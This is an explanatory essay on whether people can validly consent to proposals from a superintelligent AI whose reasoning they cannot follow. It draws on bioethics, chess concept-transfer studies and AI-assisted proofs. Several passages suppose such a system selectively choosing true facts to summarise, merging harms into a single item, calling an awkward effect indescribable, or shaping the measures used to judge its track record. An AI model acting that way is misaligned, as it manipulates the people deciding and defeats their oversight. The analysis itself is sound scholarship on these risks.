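# Informed consent to proposals humans cannot follow: surrogates, fiduciaries and personal AI advocates

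## What informed consent requires and why a far more capable proposer strains it

Informed consent is permission that a person gives, freely and with adequate information, for someone else to do something that affects them. Most of the thinking about it comes from medicine and medical research, where a patient normally has to agree before a surgeon operates, and a volunteer before a trial begins. It also matters in business, sexual ethics and political philosophy. On the usual account, people must understand what they agree to. This is already hard when a surgeon explains an operation to a frightened patient, and it becomes much harder if the proposal comes from an AI system whose reasons no human could follow.

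### What consent does

Suppose a doctor judges an abnormal mole on a man's neck to be an early skin cancer. Pressing a swab of liquid nitrogen against it without asking would trespass on his body, however good her diagnosis, but it wrongs nobody if she first explains the procedure and he agrees. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, use this case to explain how consent works. The man has a right that others keep off his body, which includes the power to release them from that duty. He uses that power when he consents. Many philosophers speak of the moral "magic" of consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Consent is valid when it permits an act that would otherwise wrong the person.

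People consent to an act under some description of it. A man who agrees to a testicular exam as a check for cancer has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. A valid refusal generally has to meet lower requirements than valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because of a simple misunderstanding that there is no time to correct. His doctors still may not strap him to the bed, although an uninformed agreement might not have permitted them to operate.

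Consent also doesn't make a bad tool safe. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, an essay on medical AI, warns against letting deference to the patient's choice replace rigorous standards.

Requiring consent gives patients power over people who know more medicine. Plato saw no reason for this. He thought the sick should go to the physician, much as people who need governing should go to someone able to govern. The simplest justification for consent is that it protects patients, because they know their own aims and care more about their own good than the doctor does, and because doctors can be overconfident. This justification weakens as the expert improves, and it would be weakest against an expert that was almost never wrong. Two other justifications hold up better because they don't depend on the patient being the better judge. One is autonomy, which means running one's own life by one's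 own plan. The other is non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, and it gains force as the gap in knowledge widens. Neither explains every case. For example, non-domination has trouble explaining why doctors would still have to ask for consent if they were supervised so closely that they could not mistreat anyone.

### Five conditions, and how each can fail

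Bioethicists usually divide valid consent into five conditions, and the man with the mole can illustrate all of them. He must have decision-making capacity, the ability to make this particular decision. If dementia makes him forget the risks the doctor described before he can weigh them, his "yes" doesn't count. The disclosure requirement obliges whoever seeks consent to tell the person certain facts. The doctor fails it if she knows that the freezing may leave lasting numbness and doesn't tell him. The understanding requirement is that the person grasp certain facts, though how much he has to grasp is disputed. He might hear every word and still think the swab is a test instead of a treatment. His choice must also be voluntary, and it isn't if the doctor threatens to stop treating his diabetes unless he agrees.

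Finally, the patient has to authorize the act with a signature, a word or at least a nod. Suppose he understands everything and is leaning towards going ahead, but asks to sleep on it. If the doctor starts anyway, she acts without his consent, even if he was about to agree.

### From the doctor's judgment to the patient's choice

For most of its history, medicine required little of this. An ancient Hippocratic text advised physicians to "conceal most things from the patient." Research changed first. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten rules for experiments on people, *The Nuremberg Code*. The first rule makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to decide. The experimenter must disclose the experiment's purpose, method, foreseeable hazards and possible effects on the subject's "health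 or person." Practice lagged behind, and in 1963 three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients, most of whom had been told only about a skin test for immunity. In ordinary clinical care, meanwhile, the norm gradually shifted from trusting the doctor's decisions to putting patients in charge of their own treatment. From the 1970s bioethicists defended this change mainly on grounds of autonomy, and consent requirements grew stricter. More recently the requirements have loosened a little, at least in research. In 2018 US regulators widened the range of minimal-risk studies that may go ahead without full consent procedures.

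### Who is able to decide

Once patients made the decisions, doctors needed a fair way to tell who was able to make them. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, listed four skills found in the legal standards for competence, and most theorists still accept some version of the list.

Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four abilities. A stroke patient who thinks clearly but cannot speak or move even an eyelid lacks it, because nobody can learn what the patient has decided. Understanding means grasping the basic relevant facts, and appreciation means believing that they apply to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman who lacks appreciation. Her surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they have told her, including that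 she may die without the operation, but she keeps talking about what she will do once her feet have healed. The fourth ability is reasoning, which includes weighing risks against benefits. Theorists leave its standard vague, probably because a strict one would disqualify most people.

Some think appreciation should also require that the person be able to imagine what each outcome would feel like and use this in deciding. Psychologists have found that most people are very bad at this, so many ordinary adults would fail a test that required it.

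Clinicians judge capacity separately for each decision. They once relied on general tests of orientation, with tasks such as counting back from 100 by sevens, but a person who fails those may still be able to make a simple choice about treatment. Someone drowsy from medication may be able to choose between doses. For each decision, though, clinicians must judge that the person either has capacity or lacks it, because someone must have the final say. If the person lacks capacity, a surrogate makes the decision for them.

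Doctors may not conclude that a patient lacks capacity merely because they dislike the patient's choice. Any acceptable test of capacity must also find most ordinary adults capable most of the time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats failing this requirement as reason enough to reject a theory of capacity.

### A proposer that outstrips every human

A superintelligent system is an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A program that excels only at the board game Go doesn't qualify. Their definition doesn't require the system to be all-knowing or all-powerful, so its predictions can be wrong.

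Such systems do not exist yet, but developers now plan for them. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits might also narrow the gap between what a system proposes and what people can understand.

People can often check a proof they would never have found, so a system's superior ability does not by itself make its reasons unintelligible. But superior ability does undermine the layperson's usual way of checking an expert, which is to ask another expert. If one specialist cannot follow a proposal, a whole research field may not be able to either.

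A digital mind is an AI system that may have interests of its own that count morally. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define the term more narrowly as a computer system capable of subjective experience. In early 2025 they surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. A system could be superintelligent, a digital mind, or both.

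If it is both, its proposals to humans are offers from an interested party as well as expert advice. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that the interests of digital minds could compete with human ones. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, they write, there would be a strong case for favouring the digital minds in a time of scarcity. Someone who bids for a house may know its value far better than the owner, and may be honest about it, but the owner would be foolish to treat the bid as a valuation. The owner has to decide whether to agree, and the bidder's expertise cannot settle that.

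Any treatment that alters a person's body would normally need consent, even if the proposer had no interests of its own. If the proposer has a stake in the outcome, that is a reason to demand more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent tends to grow with the risk and impact of an intervention, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. Human doctors have conflicts too, over fees and careers, but patients know roughly what those are, while they might have no idea what a digital mind wants.

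### The treatment offer

A superintelligent system offers a woman of sixty a single treatment. The system has an excellent record, and it predicts that the treatment will give her twenty more healthy years, but it cannot explain in human terms how the treatment works. It also tells her that the treatment will have one lasting effect that no human language has a word for. She cannot tell whether the system has a stake in her answer.

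Some of the five conditions are easily met. She can sign a form, nobody threatens her, and if she declines she keeps the life she would have had anyway. The twenty years may be what bioethicists call an undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it clouds judgment, but she would struggle to weigh the unnamed effect even if the offer were unattractive.

Disclosure is a stranger case. Bromwich and Millum compare two researchers testing a drug. One knows of risks A and B, discloses both, and adds that there may be undiscovered risks. The other makes the same disclosure but also knows of risk C. Both groups of volunteers understand the same things, but only the first researcher obtains valid consent, because the second withholds something. The system differs from both researchers because it knows about the effect and may be willing to describe it, but could not give her any description.

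The remaining requirement is understanding. Her not understanding the mechanism is probably the lesser problem, since many patients take drugs without knowing how they work. Not understanding the effect is more serious, because it is lasting and *The Nuremberg Code* requires experimenters to disclose effects on the subject's person. The effect might be something like a change of mood, or something the word "mood" doesn't help describe. If she agrees, she agrees to "the treatment, including whatever that is", and it is unclear how much consent to so loose a description can permit.

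Her capacity to decide also looks strange. She could easily decide about a hip replacement, and she believes everything the system tells her, unlike the woman with gangrene, who could state the facts but did not believe them. Yet she cannot state the fact that may matter most. Nothing is wrong with her, and every other adult would fail at the same point. If there were only one such offer, most adults would still be capable most of the time. But if systems like this one came to make most of the important proposals in people's lives, then under the usual test nearly everyone would lack capacity for the decisions that mattered, a result that theorists of capacity have agreed to treat as intolerable.

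Her refusal would be valid, at least on the ordinary view of refusal, but it is unclear whether she can validly consent. If no human can validly consent to what no human can grasp, the requirement that was supposed to give her control of her life would deprive her of twenty years of it. Bromwich and Millum hold that any plausible account of consent must make valid consent possible, though they had ordinary medical research in mind, and it isn't obvious that the demand extends to a proposal no human can grasp. But if her signature is enough, a system could get permission for almost anything by saying that the awkward part can't be put into words, because she can't tell whether it is indescribable or the system is withholding the description.

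Can the patient consent alone, and if not, who could help her? Her doctor and family can't follow the proposal any better than she can. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues that institutions that protect autonomy can make imperfectly informed consent valid. This offers some hope, but someone would have to explain what such an institution does for a patient when nobody in it understands the treatment either.

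## Four kinds of comprehension gap

Whether anyone could help the woman of sixty with the treatment offer depends on why she can't understand it. A comprehension gap is the difference between what a proposal involves and what the person asked to consent can understand of it. It can have four causes.

| What the person lacks | What would close the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information that someone is withholding | Disclosure | A surgeon doesn't mention that the operation often causes numbness |
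| Time or expertise | Study | A patient can't interpret her own scan |
| Concepts | Learning new ones, if she can | A doctor tries to explain infection to someone who has never heard of germs |
| A mind able to follow the reasoning | No explanation | Possibly some of a superintelligent system's reasons |

The size of a gap depends on the person as well as the proposal. A radiologist with a tumour has much less to learn than a layperson with the same tumour. Reasoning beyond human minds is the exception, because nobody could follow it. It is also the only cause for which nobody can give a definite example. A drug that works in a way no scientist understands doesn't belong in the table, since the doctor has no explanation that the patient lacks.

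### Where medicine stands today

In ordinary medicine, patients mostly lack expertise. A heart patient could in principle spend ten years learning cardiology. She doesn't have time to do that before her operation, but she can ask a second cardiologist.

Some of the worst comprehension gaps in medical AI are the easiest to close. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify a chest X-ray with no radiologist on site. Nobody tells the patients that a program analysed the image, how often it errs, or how to get a human to look at it. In Ghana, people who type their symptoms into a health chatbot may not realise that an AI system is deciding whether to refer them. A few sentences of disclosure would close most of this gap.

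The software's internal reasoning is a separate problem, since even developers often can't interpret such systems. But patients don't need to understand that reasoning if someone has independently checked the results. Researchers in Tanzania compared the tuberculosis software's scores with laboratory cultures. Given one person with the disease and one without, the software would score the person with the disease higher about 84% of the time.

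A comprehension gap can last for years even when it would be easy to close. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a simple statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information. Defendants couldn't see how it worked because the developer claimed trade secrecy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing but required warnings about its limitations.

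### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Rost calls COMPAS a case of "opacity without incomprehensibility." Opaque reasoning is hidden or unexplained, but a human could follow it if it were disclosed and explained. No human could follow incomprehensible reasoning, even with full access to it. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can understand it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Better tools for inspecting AI systems could remove opacity but not incomprehensibility.

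Rost asks whether a superintelligent system could legitimately govern people, but the distinction between opaque and incomprehensible matters just as much for one patient. A better explanation or a better-qualified friend can help her if the treatment is merely opaque to her, but not if it is incomprehensible.

Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case with superintelligence, because a system that owes its advantage to mental operations humans can't perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason in human terms. This seems too quick, since a system might do better just by trying more possibilities and never tiring, in which case a specialist could accept each step of its argument. Rost concedes that if the reasoning turns out to be only opaque, not incomprehensible, the problem becomes an engineering one.

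### Options that human concepts fit badly

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, gives a different reason for pessimism. He argues that a superintelligent system will probably have options that no human could have thought of, and that human concepts will fit these options awkwardly at best. No human can give an example of such an option, so he uses the analogy of humans who serve ants.

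In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms, release them beside the ants' nests and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus breaks out, they steer infected ants away from the nest. They may not develop an antifungal, because ants could not understand it, and many colonies collapse.

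Ants offered a treatment could not tell whether it was an antifungal or an anteater farm, because in both cases large creatures would be doing something baffling, supposedly on their behalf. A rule against everything the ants can't understand would block both the farm and the cure.

The comparison with ants makes the argument look stronger than it is, since ants, unlike people, cannot read, write or go to university. Conitzer considers the reply that a superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute usefully. He doubts this because humans appeared only recently, and it would be odd if they were already close to the limit of possible understanding. They also still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it.

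Quantum physics also shows that a theory can be unintuitive and still usable, since physicists calculate with it very accurately and engineers build devices that depend on it. Nobody knows whether some important truths are wholly beyond human understanding. The question matters less than it seems to for a patient who has a month to decide, because she also could not learn a concept that takes thirty years to understand.

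### What can stay clear when the mechanism is not

Someone who can't follow how a treatment works may still understand a good deal about it. She can ask what will happen to her, whether she could reverse it, who gains, and what she would lose by refusing. Legislators judge a central bank in roughly the same way. Few could run the bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation is on target.

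Rost traces the idea to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people can have good reason to follow an authority whose reasoning they don't understand if they can assess its track record. Rost sees two difficulties in assessing a superintelligent authority's record. Its actions may change so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. It could also foresee which measures people will judge it by and shape those measures. He suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

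The clearest part of the treatment offer is the twenty healthy years. The woman knows what a healthy year is, and doctors could count how many earlier patients are alive and well, although checking the full promise would take twenty years. It is just as clear that refusing would mean giving up those years. She doesn't need to understand the mechanism, which may be beyond everyone, if the outcomes are good and well documented.

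A different sort of gap arises when she doesn't know whether the system has a stake in her answer. She understands the question but hasn't been told. A disclosure she could trust would close this gap, unless the system's interests are so strange that she lacks the concepts for them.

The lasting effect is harder to classify. She can understand that it is irreversible, but the lack of a word for it doesn't show which kind of gap this is, since people recognise many things they can't describe, such as the smell of a particular house. She may lack only a word, she may lack a concept she could learn, or the effect may be something no human could ever understand. The remedy is different in each case.

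### Why true summaries are not enough

A summary from the system can mislead her even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a proposal has 20 material consequences, meaning ones that could reasonably change her decision, and the summary has room for 5. The proposer can then choose from 15,504 different sets of 5, each of which would make a true summary.

If only one of the 20 consequences would make her refuse, 11,628 of the summaries, or three-quarters, leave it out. A proposer that chose a summary at random would probably omit that consequence, and one that wanted her signature could make sure to omit it without lying.

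Doctors also choose what to mention, but when one leaves something out, another can look at the full list and object. If nobody else can follow the proposal, nobody will notice which 15 consequences are missing. Asking the system for the 5 that matter most to her helps only if it ranks the consequences honestly and by her values. The system also decides what counts as one consequence, so it could split a single benefit into four items and combine several harms into one.

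A longer summary would help only with consequences that she has the concepts to understand. Conitzer's humans could truthfully tell the ants, day after day, that they had just killed another anteater beside the nest, but they couldn't tell them about the farm in ant terms, however long the report was.

Inviting her to ask questions has the same weakness, because someone who lacks the relevant concept doesn't know what to ask about. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) presents a theoretical model of learning in which a person who knows more concepts can seek out more informative evidence.

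### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn new concepts from a machine, and the best evidence comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans didn't have.

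To choose a move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers searched for simple patterns of internal activity that separated the continuation it chose from the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Next they discarded concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

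Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each test, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

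In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards, even though Schut and colleagues say their description may not fully capture it. This is mildly encouraging for the woman and her unnamed effect, because people can apparently start to use an idea before anyone has put it into words.

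The study had only four participants and no comparison group, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and seeing AlphaZero's play may only have primed the grandmasters to look for odd moves. They were also among the best players in the world, learning concepts that the researchers had selected for being teachable. A patient would start with far less knowledge of medicine than the grandmasters had of chess.

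Later results are mixed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) trained people on electrical circuits and tested them on two related subjects. Explanations generated by a language model were not enough to teach them a general strategy for choosing informative examples, though models have improved a great deal since.

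In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems act as tutors that work out what a learner already knows, introduce new words for the machine's concepts and teach them step by step. The method relies on a cooperative model, and they warn that it is less suitable for high-stakes situations if the model might deceive. In the treatment offer, the tutor would also be the party seeking consent.

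The woman would at least have a way to check whether she had learned something or only felt that she had. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that the strongest test of a machine's teaching is whether people can afterwards solve problems or make predictions that they couldn't before. If she had learned the concept, she might be able to predict how earlier patients would describe some part of their lives.

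### A proof that specialists caught up with

In 2026 a gap in computer science closed within weeks. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², where n is the length of the list. Decades of work had produced only slightly faster methods, and many researchers assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered it to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

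An internal research model at the AI company Anthropic produced the core of the algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. A person would need roughly 800 hours to read that much text. In September, Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two computer scientists, who worked to understand it, then simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one part with results that specialists already knew. By mid-October, Karingula and Lovett (2026) had used AI systems to help produce a simpler proof of a slightly weaker result, in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. Checking the central identity in this proof takes a few lines of school algebra.

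The specialists could come to understand the argument because the model had built on ideas from their own field, including an algebraic identity from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities and failed. They had the concepts but lacked time and a lucky choice of starting point. So the case is good evidence that people can follow an argument that none of them could find, but weaker evidence that they can follow one that needs concepts nobody has.

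### Checking without understanding

Anthropic also had a model verify the main 3SUM results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. By then people understood the argument, but mathematicians can now also know that a theorem is true before they understand why. Language models drove the research behind *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), a result about when random logical formulas stop having solutions. Lean checked the proof, and the author does not claim that any human independently verified every step.

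Humans still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), which also has a Lean-checked proof, warns that its formal definitions could contain errors even though the author inspected them.

Most proposals to people have no such checker, because a checker needs an exact statement and agreed rules for proving it. "This treatment would be good for her" has neither, and nor do most job offers and financial plans. A system could perhaps prove that the treatment extends life in some mathematical model of the human body, but no proof can establish that the model matches her body. Whether the longer life would be better also depends partly on what she values. A mathematician can usually inspect the definitions behind a proof in an afternoon, but in her case most of the difficulty is in the definitions.

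Clinical trials are medicine's closest equivalent to a checker, since they can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows how. But they take years, and they show what happened to groups rather than what will happen to one patient. They also measure only the outcomes their designers thought to include, and nobody would know how to measure an effect that no human can describe.

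## How much a person must understand for consent to be valid

A sceptic could argue that the woman of sixty has no way of validly accepting the treatment offer:

1. Valid consent requires the person to understand the material facts.
2. No human can understand the material facts of some superintelligent proposals.
3. So no human can validly consent to those proposals.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks she may say yes must reject one of them. Research ethicists have treated the first premise as almost self-evident since Nuremberg, but several philosophers now deny it. Whether the second is true depends on what makes a fact material, and in particular on whether she needs to know how the treatment works or only what it will do to her.

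### The standard view and unknown risks

Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, call the position behind the first premise the "standard view." On this view, researchers must disclose certain facts because people must understand them, so the two requirements cover the same facts. Millum and Bromwich reject the view but find it in all the major statements of research ethics. Under one set of international guidelines, researchers should disclose 26 items, plus nine more in special contexts, and make sure participants have adequately understood them. The legal scholar Alexander Capron thought comprehension essential because "the act of disclosure would otherwise be pointless."

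Defenders of the standard view disagree about which facts belong on the list. David Wendler and Christine Grady include whatever bears on the person's interests. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp include whatever the person would consider relevant to the decision, because they regard valid consent as an autonomous act. The treatment's unnamed effect seems to belong on both lists. But neither version has to require full knowledge. On a charitable reading, a participant needs only a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

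Undiscovered risks are a problem for the standard view. Almost everyone thinks volunteers in a drug trial can consent, yet they cannot know all the facts that bear on their interests, because the trial exists to discover some of those facts. The first section's example of the two researchers supports the same point. Both groups of volunteers understood exactly the same things, but only the researcher who hid risk C failed to get valid consent.

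A defender could reply that people must understand only what they are able to understand. Millum and Bromwich answer with another case, in which a volunteer's acquaintance has just read an unpublished study that reports risk C. Under this rule, the volunteer's consent would be invalid because he could have learned of the risk by asking, even though the researcher had no way of knowing about it. The rule works even worse when the proposer is superintelligent. People would not have to understand facts that no human can grasp, so the stranger a proposal was, the less they would have to understand before agreeing to it. This would defeat the sceptic's argument, but it would also remove the protection where people most need it.

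### What people understand when they sign

The standard view also fits badly with ordinary practice. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants.

| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
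| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| The treatment might not succeed | 62.4% |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
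| Randomization | 52.1% |

So about a quarter of participants did not realise that they were in a study, and the figures had not improved in 30 years. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) have since updated the meta-analysis in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*. They started from an earlier estimate that only half of participants understood the components of informed consent.

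These studies partly measure memory. Some researchers questioned people within an hour of the consent process, while others waited months, and one team interviewed participants about five years after their trial. Someone who understood randomization on the day may well have forgotten it since. But people also overrate what they know. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, describe a study of rheumatology patients in Argentina in which 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. They think patients in routine care probably understand no more than trial participants, who tend to get fuller explanations. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* compared the two groups at one cancer centre, and 20% of each group could not correctly name their cancer.

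One response is to improve the consent process. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, wrote two shorter versions of a 21-page form from a real stroke-prevention trial. They asked 334 members of the public to imagine being patients, read one of the three versions and answer 14 questions. Readers of the original answered 66% correctly, compared with 79% for readers of a 14-page version in plainer language and 69% for readers of a three-page summary. Electronic forms may also help a little. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* collected 20 comparisons, in which people who used electronic forms understood at least as much as people who used paper ones.

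The other response is to conclude that consent never required so much understanding. Millum and Bromwich describe an expert panel that agreed on the facts a person must understand to consent to giving samples to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still missed some of these facts after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who had not understood them.

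The survey results cannot settle which response is right. If valid consent requires understanding the whole list, much research is proceeding without it, and researchers must do better or stop. If most of these participants did give valid consent, the requirement is wrong. Choosing between these views takes a moral judgement. The lack of outcry about the figures is only weak evidence that the consent was valid, because people also get used to real wrongs. Reform would help the woman of sixty much less, because plainer language helps readers who lack time or expertise but cannot supply a concept that nobody has. Anyone who holds that consent requires understanding every material fact can therefore call for reform in response to the stroke trial, but has no answer to the sceptic.

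### Sreenivasan's argument and Bromwich's reply

In the *Lancet* in 2003, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan made an influential case for requiring less understanding. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) sets out his argument and then replies to it. Sreenivasan's argument is that understanding lets people protect their interests, but sometimes those interests are already safe. He has in mind trials that are past the first phase of testing, have ethics committee approval, and offer the participants themselves more benefit than risk. He argues that a competent adult who joins such a trial after proper disclosure gives valid consent, even if she has misunderstood how the risks compare with the benefits. In his view, if a reliable and independent judge finds the balance favourable, consent given in ignorance should be treated the same way as refusal given in ignorance.

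He has since reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded talk from the University of Oxford, he argues that autonomy supports a right to waive the standard disclosure, so autonomy cannot also require everyone to understand that disclosure.

Bromwich replies that almost no trial meets Sreenivasan's conditions. Even a trial that compares two accepted treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies, which carry risks and don't benefit the patient. The exceptions are studies that only record the results of ordinary care. People in those studies who believe their treatment is meant to help them are right, so they have no misunderstanding to excuse.

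Bromwich also rejects the comparison between consenting out of ignorance and refusing out of ignorance. Someone who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may lose a benefit, but nobody has intruded on her body. If she consents out of ignorance and the doctor goes ahead, the doctor violates her right to be left alone. This seems correct, and it matters more for the treatment offer than the point about trials does, because the woman is not a research subject and the treatment might be good for her.

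Bromwich keeps one part of Sreenivasan's argument, his claim that the duty to disclose is separate from the need to understand and that people have confused the two.

### The Brooklyn injections

The Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital case of 1963 shows what difference this separation makes. Patients expecting a skin test received live cancer cells, because researchers wanted to know how quickly a weakened body would reject foreign cells. The physician who obtained most of the consents told patients about an injection of cells and a lump that would go away within a few weeks, but not that the procedure was experimental. The researchers feared that the word "cancer" would frighten people who were already ill. They also thought it immaterial that the cells were cancerous, since the body would react to any foreign cells.

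Everyone in the debate agrees that these patients did not give valid consent, but they disagree about why. On the standard view, the patients failed to understand something important. Bromwich and Millum say instead that the researchers took control of the decision by choosing what the patients could consider. They call this "fraudulent disclosure", and it requires no bad intentions. It happens whenever someone asking for consent withholds or misrepresents a fact they know and have reason to believe could affect the answer. The researchers' worry about the word "cancer" is good evidence that they had such a reason.

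The two explanations lead to different conclusions if the facts change slightly. Suppose the physician had said plainly that the cells were cancerous, and one patient had been too bored to listen. Bromwich and Millum describe a similar volunteer, who reads the consent form for an asthma study for two minutes, goes back to daytime television and signs. Her consent is invalid on the standard view, but on theirs it may be valid, because she had a fair chance to learn the facts and nobody kept them from her.

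If nobody in 1963 could have known the cells were cancerous, the patients would have been just as ignorant of a fact that mattered to them, but nobody would have controlled their decision by hiding it.

On this account, the person consenting has to understand much less than the person asking for consent has to disclose. The person asking must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

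### Understanding enough to give permission

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) requires a person to understand only three things: that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to. These requirements follow from treating consent as something people do with words or gestures. If a doctor asks to take blood and the patient thinks she asked about the traffic, his "yes" isn't consent. But he can consent to a blood test without knowing its purpose or risks, just as he can lend someone his car for an hour without asking why.

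Knowing what one is consenting to is the hardest of the three to define, because any act has many true descriptions. "I'd like to do something to your body" is too vague, and neither party could follow an account of each molecule. Millum and Bromwich look for the description that captures which permissions will change. For a blood draw, both sides must understand that the doctor, and nobody else, may now put a needle in the patient's arm and remove some blood. They can infer much of this from context. A patient who agrees to a blood draw, for example, has not agreed to give two pints, even if nobody mentioned the amount.

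By this test, the Brooklyn patients may have understood enough, because they knew they were agreeing to an injection of cells. But arguably, someone who agrees to a skin test has not agreed to receive cancer cells, any more than the other patient agreed to lose two pints, and in that case the consent failed in two ways.

The list of what a person must understand is so short that it can look dangerous. But on Millum and Bromwich's account, a great deal can be wrong with a decision even when the consent is valid. They consider a man called Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant, and then signs. His consent may be valid, but enrolling him still seems wrong. Their explanation is that researchers have a separate duty of care to help people decide well, which grows stricter as the stakes rise.

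*When Understanding Fails* argues that valid consent takes more than a good opportunity to learn the facts. It discusses vaccine trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, including some that raised the dose step by step until participants became ill. It argues that volunteers had to understand this purpose because it breaks the norms of the medicine they were used to. It proposes that people must understand when a request departs from those norms. The Brooklyn injections would also fail this test, since hospital patients normally expect an injection to be part of their care.

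### Being in a good enough position to decide

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) thinks both sides are partly right. Whoever asks for consent must take reasonable steps to put the other person in a good position to decide. If she consents because they failed to do so, her consent is invalid. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 and disclosed every danger then known took reasonable steps, but one who did the same in 2000 without mentioning the radioactivity did not.

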